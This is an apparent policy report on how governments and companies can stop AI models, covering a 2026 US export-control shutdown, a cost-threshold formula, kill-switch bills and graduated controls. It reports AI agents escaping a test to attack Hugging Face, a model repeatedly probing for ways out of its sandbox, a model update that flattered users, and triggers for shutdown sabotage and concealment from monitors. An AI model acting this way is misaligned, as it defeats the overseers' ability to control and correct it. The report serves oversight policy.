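Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the government on June 23. It claimed to have "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It also argues that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

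Politicians abroad reacted mainly to their dependence on American companies. The British member of Parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Few hospitals can have come to rely on Fable 5 within three days, but these politicians were alarmed that Washington could also cut off a model they did rely on. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The European Commission said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners.

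European researchers disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats.

The order also harmed security. Organizations had used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in important software, and Axios reports that losing it set back allies' cyber capabilities. Competitors gained as well. Within a day of the order, the Chinese company Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used a month later to investigate the attack on its systems. Zhipu's shares closed 33% higher the following Monday, according to *Investor and Informant*.

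Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. While the order was in force, the forecasting firm FutureSearch estimated that in a bad case the company would be worth about $627 billion after 90 days. That estimate rose toward $720 billion after the order ended, while the median forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion.

### Speed, precision and evidence

The lever was fast. Anthropic cut off its users less than five hours after the letter arrived, and about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent.

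It was also very imprecise. Lutnick said he was worried about military intelligence users in a few countries, but the license requirement covered every foreign national and the suspension covered Americans too. According to Axios, Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries on its own. Checking passports at sign-up would have solved only part of the problem, because many people use a model through another company's software. The order could apply to any internal tool or agent that passes requests to the model, according to National Law Review.

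The evidence was thin for such a broad measure. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. The NSA's review of Amazon's report was a useful check, but the decision also depended on whether other models could do the same things.

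In June, Fable 5 was answering its users' requests on servers that Anthropic controlled, and Anthropic obeyed the order. No AI system was out of control. The case is good evidence that a government can quickly stop a closed model whose developer cooperates, but it doesn't show whether a government could stop a model that resists or a copy on somebody else's computers.

### A threshold for pulling a lever

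Suppose an overseer has to decide whether to shut down a model. Let *p* be the probability that the model will otherwise cause serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *e* the share of it that the shutdown would prevent. Let *C* be the collateral cost, meaning the harm that the shutdown does to people and services that were not its target. The shutdown prevents *peH* of harm on average and costs *C*. It is worthwhile when *peH* is greater than *C*, or

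*p* > *C*/(*eH*).

The figures below are invented, with *H* set at $100 billion throughout.

| Measure | *C* | *e* | Pull when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | $2 billion | 0.8 | 2.5% |
| Weak shutdown that misses most of the harm | $2 billion | 0.2 | 10% |
| Full shutdown of a model that many businesses depend on | $10 billion | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| Partial measure, such as blocking one kind of request | $0.1 billion | 0.5 | 0.2% |

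An overseer who also has the partial measure should order the full shutdown only when *p* exceeds about 6.3%, rather than 2.5%. In billions of dollars, the full shutdown yields 80*p* − 2 on average and the partial measure yields 50*p* − 0.1, so the full shutdown is better only if 30*p* is greater than 1.9. Having the cheaper option lets the overseer act much earlier and makes the full shutdown the right choice less often.

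The main disagreement in June was about *e*. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or a Chinese model, withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent almost none of the harm. At *e* = 0.01, the threshold probability for a $2 billion shutdown is 200%, which is impossible to reach, so the shutdown could not be justified. The government assumed a much higher *e*. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos.

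The order was probably a mistake on the evidence available that day, because officials could have learned more about *e* before acting. Anthropic had compared the results with GPT-5.5 by that evening, and government testers could probably have repeated the comparison within a few days. Waiting that long is dangerous when attackers are already using a flaw, but researchers at a friendly company found this one. The fact that the feared attack never came doesn't show that the order was a mistake. If overseers act whenever *p* reaches 2.5%, and their estimates are accurate, then 39 of 40 such shutdowns will look unnecessary afterward.

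OpenAI made the opposite mistake 15 days later, when its staff did not pause a hacking test after agents had misused an internal service. Suppose that pausing the test would have cost $1 million and had an 80% chance of preventing a break-in that would do $100 million of damage. Pausing would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a break-in was above 1.25%. The responders had already seen the agents use that service to get into the network.

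### What the formula leaves open

Nobody knows *p*, because there is no record of AI catastrophes like the millions of past cases insurers use to estimate the chance of a house fire. The formula is still useful for identifying which disagreements matter. If the only option is the $2 billion shutdown, an official who thinks the chance of harm is 5% and a developer who thinks it is 1% will disagree about whether to use it. Both should accept the partial measure, which has a threshold of 0.2%, and the official should prefer it to the shutdown.

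Human extinction has no agreed price, so *H* is undefined in the worst case. Multiplying 8 billion people by $10 million each, which is close to the value US agencies use when they weigh small risks to life, gives $80,000 trillion. The threshold for a $2 billion shutdown then falls to about one in 32 million. No developer could show that its model's risk was below that, so the government would have to switch off every advanced model and keep it off. If *H* is infinite, any possibility of extinction justifies any cost, and the formula can't be used to separate serious warnings from silly ones.

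Regulators sometimes avoid pricing lives by limiting the probability of disaster directly. Aviation authorities, for instance, want the chance of a failure that would destroy an airliner to be below about one in a billion per flight hour. An AI regulator could set a similar limit, but it would still have to estimate *p*, and engineers understand aircraft parts far better than they understand how a model will behave.

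### Dependence raises the cost

The June shutdown caused fairly little disruption for most customers because the models were three days old and Opus 4.8 was still running. Withdrawing a model after two years of use would cause much more. Birchall (2026) reports in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* that Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers and that its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa has grown more than ninefold in a year. Marc Warner, the head of the British AI company Faculty, told him that businesses had no ready alternative.

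Outages give an idea of *C* without anyone pulling a lever. In October 2025, a fault in one group of Amazon data centers disrupted banks, shops and messaging services for much of a day. The next month, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that relays much of the web's traffic, left many people unable to reach ChatGPT or Claude for several hours. But people can often postpone their work for a few hours, so short outages understate the harm a long shutdown would do. Mondaq gives the example of an accounting firm that uses an AI agent to sign up new clients. The firm might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for months could be disastrous.

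Even a planned withdrawal can be hard to carry through. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users complained about losing a model they relied on or felt attached to. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. No safety emergency was involved, but an official who ordered a popular model withdrawn would face the same anger.

Switching to another model can take months. The Pentagon had strong reasons to leave Anthropic after their dispute over military uses of AI. About three months later, it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other systems, according to Fortune (2026), so up to a third remained. An ordinary company may have to recheck its data-handling rules and its promises to customers before it switches, as National Law Review advises.

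If *C* started at $2 billion and doubled every year while *H* and *e* stayed the same, the threshold would rise from 2.5% to 20% after three years and pass 100% in the sixth. The lever would still work as well as before, but no one could justify using it. In reality, *H* would probably grow too, because more capable and more widely used systems can do more damage, so the threshold would rise only if growing dependence raised *C* faster than *H* grew.

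Businesses can lower *C* by keeping a second supplier, an older model or a manual procedure ready. Mondaq recommends all three, and warns that Anthropic's standard terms exclude liability for losses from a suspension. But if the backup is an equally capable model, an attacker can switch to it too, so *e* falls along with *C*. If both fall by half, the threshold doesn't change. Backups that can do the business's ordinary work but are no good for hacking avoid this problem.

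### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators in other fields have long faced the problem of sanctions that are too drastic to use. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid. At its base, where most cases should end, a regulator tries to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, the regulator moves up through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and license suspension, and finally revokes the license. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

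Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will rarely use it, because using it for anything but the worst offenses is politically and morally unacceptable. Companies know this, so the threat does little to deter them.

Suppose a developer can gain $50 million by ignoring a safety demand. A shutdown would cost the developer $10 billion, but the developer thinks there is only a 0.1% chance that the regulator will impose one. The expected penalty is $10 million, so the developer still gains by ignoring the demand. If the regulator could instead impose a $200 million fine, and the developer thought there was a 50% chance that it would, the expected penalty would be $100 million, which is enough to make the developer comply. The fine deters more than the shutdown because the developer thinks the regulator is much more likely to impose it.

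In *Smart Regulation* (1998), Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky warned that climbing the pyramid step by step is unsuitable where the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, since a nuclear plant might explode while the regulator is still working out how far to escalate. An AI system that is copying itself to other computers presents the same problem. The pyramid also depends on the regulator and the company dealing with each other repeatedly, and a criminal group running a stolen model would not keep dealing with a regulator.

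Robert Baldwin and Julia Black added in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that companies break rules for many reasons, and that harsher penalties do little when a company doesn't know how to comply. Likewise, no sanction could have made Anthropic meet officials' reported demand for jailbreak safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts told Herrera and Nolan that no known technique can achieve this.

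These objections mostly concern the order of the steps. Braithwaite himself says a regulator should normally start at the base but can start higher when the danger is great enough. A regulator that may have to go straight to the top in some cases still benefits from intermediate sanctions in others.

### Does the June order count against the pyramid?

The US government used a drastic option about a day after hearing of the problem, although Ayres and Braithwaite's argument implies that a government with few options would be likely to hesitate. It tried persuasion first, and an official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP. But there was no step between a request and a near-total ban, and Anthropic went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in nine hours.

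The government had few formal options in between. Ten days before the order, Trump had set up a voluntary process for examining advanced models before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Officials could still have asked for the new classifier within a week, or for a temporary block on one kind of request. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

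The officials also bore little of the cost. Most of it fell on Anthropic, which the administration was already fighting in court, and on customers, many of them foreign. A decision-maker who bears a tenth of *C* will act at a tenth of the proper threshold, at 0.25% instead of 2.5% in the first example. The reluctance that Ayres and Braithwaite described depends on the regulator expecting political damage. Overuse is the greater danger when the cost falls on other people, but officials are more likely to wait too long when the shutdown would hit hospitals and voters at home.

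One order can't refute a claim about what regulators usually do, and what followed fits the pyramid quite well, because using the drastic sanction once made milder requests more effective. The government eased the controls in stages as Anthropic cooperated. A person familiar with the matter predicted to Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after the order. Later, on the day of the partial easing, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor.

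That influence could fade if the government uses the sanction again on equally thin evidence. Foreign customers would have more reason to choose models that Washington can't withdraw, such as open-weight ones. Companies might also become less willing to let outsiders test their models if a single reported flaw could take a product off the market.

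## Who has the legal power to order a stop

The US government used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, because no American law provided specifically for stopping a dangerous AI model. There was still no such law in December. The European Union, Britain and China can also restrict a model, but their laws differ greatly in how fast they work and what they don't cover.

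### What governments can already do

The US Commerce Department can impose an export license requirement by letter, with immediate effect, as the June order showed. But the requirement only restricts access by foreigners, so it could not legally stop an American company's American staff from running a dangerous agent.

The president's emergency powers are poorly suited to stopping an AI agent that a California company built and lost control of. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in a national emergency, but only if the threat comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the president can close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or the threat of one.

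President Trump considers existing law sufficient. He wrote in September that the United States already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and warned that more guardrails could undermine the country's lead over China, according to NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026). Prosecutors can charge people who use AI to break into computers, but a prosecution comes after the damage. A judge might issue an injunction within days if officials already knew whom to sue.

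The EU has the most developed standing power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request that the provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These steps suit a dispute with a company that responds to regulators, and would probably take weeks or months. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover an internal test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

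Britain's Export Control Act 2002 does not mention AI, but according to Mondaq, its controls on technology with both civilian and military uses could cover it. These controls mainly prevent transfers out of the country and would not directly stop a British company from using British technology at home. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, and could probably use them to close a data center. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

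In September 2026 the British government declined to add a power specific to AI, rejecting an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, that called for a kill switch. One objection to such a switch is that it would not stop foreign systems. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) raises this objection about systems "created in the US", and Britain indeed could not switch off a model on American servers. But that is a weaker reason to refuse a power over data centers in Britain, which might be running a foreign model or a stolen copy.

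China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, let regulators order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Regulators can also tell network companies to block foreign services that break the rules. The rules do not apply to systems that a company develops without offering them to the public. The authorities have used much blunter measures in the past, cutting most of Xinjiang's internet access for about ten months after riots there in July 2009.

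The speeds in the table are estimates, except for the American one, which comes from the June order.

| Jurisdiction | Main power | Speed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export license requirement, imposed by letter | Hours | Use by Americans at home |
| European Union | Commission request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Weeks or months | Research and testing before release |
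| United Kingdom | Emergency regulations | Hours to days | Ministers have never tried it on a technology company |
| China | Order to suspend a public service | Hours to days | Systems not offered to the public |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The secretary of homeland security would decide when to use the bill's powers after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

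The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, $100 million buys 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If that price fell by 30% a year, $100 million would buy about twice as many operations after two years. The threshold, measured in operations, would then rise while better algorithms made a dangerous model cheaper to train. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could use those updates to correct for this.

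The company running the system must also offer it to others, for example through an API, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test excludes a startup's first model, however dangerous, until at least the following year. It might also exclude a new model from an established company, unless regulators count a whole family of models as one technology. The bill would not cover someone who runs a stolen copy in secret.

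Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The list does not explicitly include halting training.

The bill also describes a graduated response. A company might first slow the system's answers, limit users' access or reduce its computing power. It might then disable a capability, suspend the system or shut it down, and move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill only tells the secretary to consider requiring these steps, although news reports have presented them as requirements. If the secretary decided against it, companies would be left with the four basic abilities, which include suspending accounts but not slowing a model down.

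The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
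- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last trigger is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and the bill sets no minimum harm for this trigger. But the emergency power applies only after an incident has happened. Strong evidence that a model is about to cause a disaster would not be enough unless the model had also done something on the list.

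An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would carry it out, preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The Department of Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no expiry date for an order.

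Breaking the general rules could cost a company $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the higher fine is about 15 times its daily revenue. For one with $50 billion, it is only 15% of daily revenue, so the company could afford to disobey for a while. The EU's maximum fine for that larger company would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the $20 million American fine. The attorney general could also seek a court order, which a large company would probably fear more than the fine.

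### Testing the bill on the two cases of 2026

The bill would probably not have authorized the June order against Anthropic, because Fable 5 had not escaped anyone's control and nobody had reported deaths or large losses. However, the bill does not repeal the export-control powers that the government used, so officials could still use those powers, which are broader and less accountable.

It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill exempts structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.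 But a company's lawyers could dispute this for days while the agents kept working. Congress could remove the doubt by specifying that the exemption ends when a system leaves its test environment.

The reporting deadline is another weakness, because the government can't order a stop to an incident it doesn't know about. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so under this rule it could have waited until August 4 to tell the government. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also allows 15 days, but cuts this to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

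### The rival proposals

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on the same day, would give the decision to the secretary of commerce. According to Mother Jones, independent experts working with the leading companies would alert the secretary to catastrophic risks. The secretary could suspend a model's training and internal use as well as its public release. That would cover much more of what happened at OpenAI than the AI Kill Switch Act would.

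The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines a critical safety incident as the theft of weights or unauthorized access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a designed evaluation and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The AI Kill Switch Act sets a lower bar, since any concealment from a monitor outside testing would be enough.

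The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch but leave the developer to decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His objection is therefore weak evidence of how a majority would vote. Republican congressman Tom Kean introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later, according to ITPro.

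California has not yet decided what to require. In an executive order of September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom told officials and outside experts to recommend changes to state law by November 16. The order does not itself require a kill switch, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. He said this September that the term kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

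The order asks the experts to consider having an independent organization continually verify that a developer's switch works, an idea the AI Kill Switch Act lacks. It also asks them to add loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack to the incidents that companies must report, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The experts include Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

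| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Who acts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Secretary of homeland security | A finding that a listed incident has occurred | The company | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Secretary of commerce | Alerts from independent verifiers and reports of incidents | The company | Before the House, with its sponsors revising it |
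| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own judgment | The company | Blocked from a fast-track vote in the Senate; a bill of the same name is before the House |
| California's executive order | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | The company | In force, but only as an instruction to study the question |

Feldgoise and colleagues also list S.5417, a Senate bill, among recent proposals to require kill switches. In September, other senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of these bills has become law.

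Like the chip bills, all the federal bills on stopping models will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes them first. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that his could still pass, but that seems unlikely given how little progress the bills had made by the fall. Senators of both parties told the Associated Press in September that they expected no action. Mark Warner of Virginia said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

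A bill has better prospects in the new Congress. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, and Lieu will join the House leadership in January as caucus chair. But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

Democrats also have to agree among themselves and with Republicans about state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding substantive obligations in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal law. Lieu also wants federal rules to set a minimum. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign any California law that follows from the order.

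### Why companies might not stop themselves

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when it would be justified. Kennedy would have the developer trigger it, which is attractive because the developer knows its own model best and can act without waiting for an order.

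Developers have a strong competitive reason not to stop. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Mother Jones that it is "very difficult to shut down progress unilaterally", since a company that does so may fall behind less careful competitors. He was talking about developing new models, but similar pressure applies to a model already in service.

The government may order a shutdown too soon, while the developer tends to wait too long. In the earlier example, a $2 billion shutdown was worthwhile if the chance of harm was above 2.5%, but officials who bore only a tenth of the cost would order it at 0.25%. Suppose the developer would bear half the cost in lost business but only 5% of the harm, because bankruptcy limits its losses. If it acted purely in its own interest, it would wait until the chance reached 25%.

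Letting either the developer or the government stop a model means fewer missed emergencies but more wrongful shutdowns. If the developer misses 40% of real emergencies and the government independently misses 50%, both miss 20%. But if each also shuts down a model in 5% of false alarms, at least one will do so in nearly 10%. Requiring both to agree would almost eliminate wrongful shutdowns but miss 70% of real emergencies. For severe dangers, letting either one act is clearly better, provided that a wrongly stopped model can return to service quickly. In practice, the government's mistakes would not be independent of the developer's, since it would get much of its information from the developer.

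In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of his supporters also says no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Mother Jones he knew of no public evidence that AI companies hold anything like a fire drill. This part of the argument is strong, and it supports Kennedy's bill as much as Lieu's.

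### Objections to scope, information and standards

Rand Paul worries that a kill-switch mandate would reach AI systems throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyzes prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act's cost and revenue thresholds address most of this concern, but the bill also covers companies that operate systems incorporating a covered model. A very large medical software company that earned $500 million that way could fall under it.

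Officials may also know too little to decide well. Mother Jones reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in June that nobody he knew there had "any frontier AI experience". Ball has since joined OpenAI, but officials' handling of the June order gives his complaint some support. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and license outside organizations to examine developers. Published criteria would help too, by forcing officials to decide before an emergency what evidence justifies each measure. But outside experts can't make up for missing alarms. On July 19, even OpenAI did not yet know what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

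In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies only meet the government's minimum instead of competing to be safer.

That can happen with detailed checklists, but the argument is less convincing for emergency shutdown, because competition has not produced reliable switches so far. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% of organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. These are mostly businesses that use AI rather than develop it, but they too could have competed on safety. The best protection against a false baseline is California's idea of repeated independent tests, especially if the testers use scenarios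 the company hasn't seen. A company that had installed a switch would then fail if its staff couldn't use it.

A mandated switch might also give attackers a new target. CyberScoop compares it to the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The comparison would be apt if officials had their own connection to every developer's servers, but under the AI Kill Switch Act the developer carries out the order, using controls that any large computer service needs anyway. Requiring two employees to approve a full shutdown would reduce the remaining risk but cause a short delay.

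Thierer's warning about China resembles Trump's. He notes that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, and he blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's weak commercial drone industry. But the drone rules held back products before anyone had done anything wrong, whereas a shutdown power imposes little burden until officials use it. The warning applies better to the Senate draft that would let the federal government block models.

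### Political misuse

The most serious objection is that a president could use the power against a disfavored company. Thierer calls a mandatory switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and says heavy-handed attempts to regulate content raise First Amendment concerns. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to take more control of advanced AI whether or not anyone approves, and fears that intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees" will end up with that control. He wants security measures that distribute some of the power. There is reason for this worry, since the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court when it ordered the June shutdown.

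The AI Kill Switch Act provides for judicial review and a report to Congress as safeguards, but both are weakened because the Act sets no deadline for the court's ruling or the report. A company could lose most of its customers before a court rules in its favor.

An expiry date would protect companies better, since officials would have to justify an order again to extend it. A 2010 Senate proposal for emergency powers over the internet, which critics called an "internet kill switch", limited measures to 30 days unless officials renewed them. Congress abandoned it, partly because of fears about free speech. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, with its seven-day limit, is a better model for AI. If Congress adopted that limit and required a judge to approve each renewal, officials would have to persuade a judge twice to keep a model offline for 18 days, as Fable 5 was.

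Safeguards in a new law would do little if officials could bypass them by using another law. A president who wanted to punish a developer could still send an export-control letter without finding that an incident had occurred. To prevent this, Congress would have to require that any emergency order to withdraw an AI model go through the new procedure, whatever law the government relies on.

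## Finer controls on running systems

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have to be proportionate to the incident, which is impossible if a company can only leave a model running or switch it off. In June, an order aimed at foreign users shut out all of Anthropic's customers. Companies can prepare at least six measures short of a full shutdown. The speeds in the table are estimates that assume the company has already done the work in the last column.

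| Measure | Speed | What it stops | What it leaves running | What the company must build first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Seconds to minutes | Harm that takes many requests | Everything else, more slowly | A count of requests for each account and agent |
| Disabling a tool or capability | Minutes for a tool, days or weeks for a new filter | One kind of action | The agent's other work | A gateway for all tool requests, or a trained classifier |
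| Restriction to vetted users | Minutes to hours | Use by strangers | Use by approved customers | A list of users it has checked |
| Revoking credentials | Seconds to about an hour | Access to the accounts behind them | The agent, and whatever it has already started | A separate identity for each agent |
| Blocking network paths | Seconds to minutes | Contact with other systems | Work on local files | A single controlled exit for the agent's traffic |
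| Return to an earlier model | Hours to a day | Faults that came with the new version | Older faults | An older version, ready to run |

### How the measures work

A rate limit caps how many requests an account or agent can make in a given time. It helps against attacks that need many requests, such as trying stolen passwords on thousands of sites, but hardly helps when one answer is enough to do harm. Attackers can also get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organizations under attack from AI agents to limit accounts, API tokens and logged-in sessions, and to slow down new sign-ups. Organizations can take these steps without knowing whose agents are attacking them.

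Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tested a hard stop combined with a cap on the number of steps, a spending ceiling, a pause until a person approves, and a breaker for agents stuck in a loop. The cap, the ceiling and the breaker take effect without anyone having to notice a problem, so they are useful at night, when nobody is watching. How well the pause works depends on the person approving. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do it.

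Disabling a tool means changing the harness so that an agent can, for example, still read documents but no longer send email. Blocking a capability in the model itself is slower. Anthropic took up to 18 days in June to produce the classifier that stopped Amazon's jailbreak.

A still finer control judges each action separately. The security company Check Point calls its version "agentic steering", which compares every action an agent plans with its assigned task, blocks the dangerous ones and suggests a safe alternative. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports that in Check Point's experiments, suggesting an alternative prevented attacks about as well as simple blocking, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no security. The results are promising, but Check Point sells security products and the results come from a research setting.

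Restricting a model to vetted users keeps it available to people with a good reason to use a dangerous capability, such as repairing software flaws. Mythos 5 returned this way in June. The approach depends on reliable vetting, and US officials distrusted one of the organizations Anthropic had added to its list of vetted users. Vetted users can also lose access. When OpenAI tightened its security last summer, researchers reported that its Trusted Access for Cyber program had revoked their access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*.

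Revoking a credential makes the issuing service stop accepting it. But some software accepts a token until it expires without checking with the issuer, so if tokens last an hour, an agent may keep its access for up to an hour after revocation. Short lifetimes also limit the damage from credentials that nobody remembers to revoke. The key that OpenAI's agents left in storage in July still worked six days later, and a key that lasted one day would have expired by then.

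*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists the NCSC's four levels of network restriction. At level 1 an agent can reach the whole internet, at level 2 only an approved list of destinations, and at level 3 only the service that runs its model. At level 4 the model runs inside the sandbox and the agent can reach nothing outside. An operator could move an agent from level 2 to level 3 in seconds if all its traffic leaves through one proxy, a server that relays traffic and can refuse it. Heaton explains that limiting network access matters even for agents that can only read, since a malicious web page can trick one into putting private data in the next web address it visits. But an approved list fails if something on it is insecure. For example, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplied them with software.

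Returning to an earlier model helps when the fault is absent from that model. OpenAI describes a model that kept looking for ways around its sandbox, where earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. Reverting to one of those would have removed the problem, but not the effects of what the newer model had already done. Reverting can also take time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company first changed the model's instructions as a stopgap, and needed about a day to return everyone to the previous version.

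A company can also apply different measures to different jobs. After deciding in August that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI let some Astra training and tests continue because they met its strictest security rules. It kept many others paused until it could move them to safer systems, starting with safety research.

### Telling one agent from another

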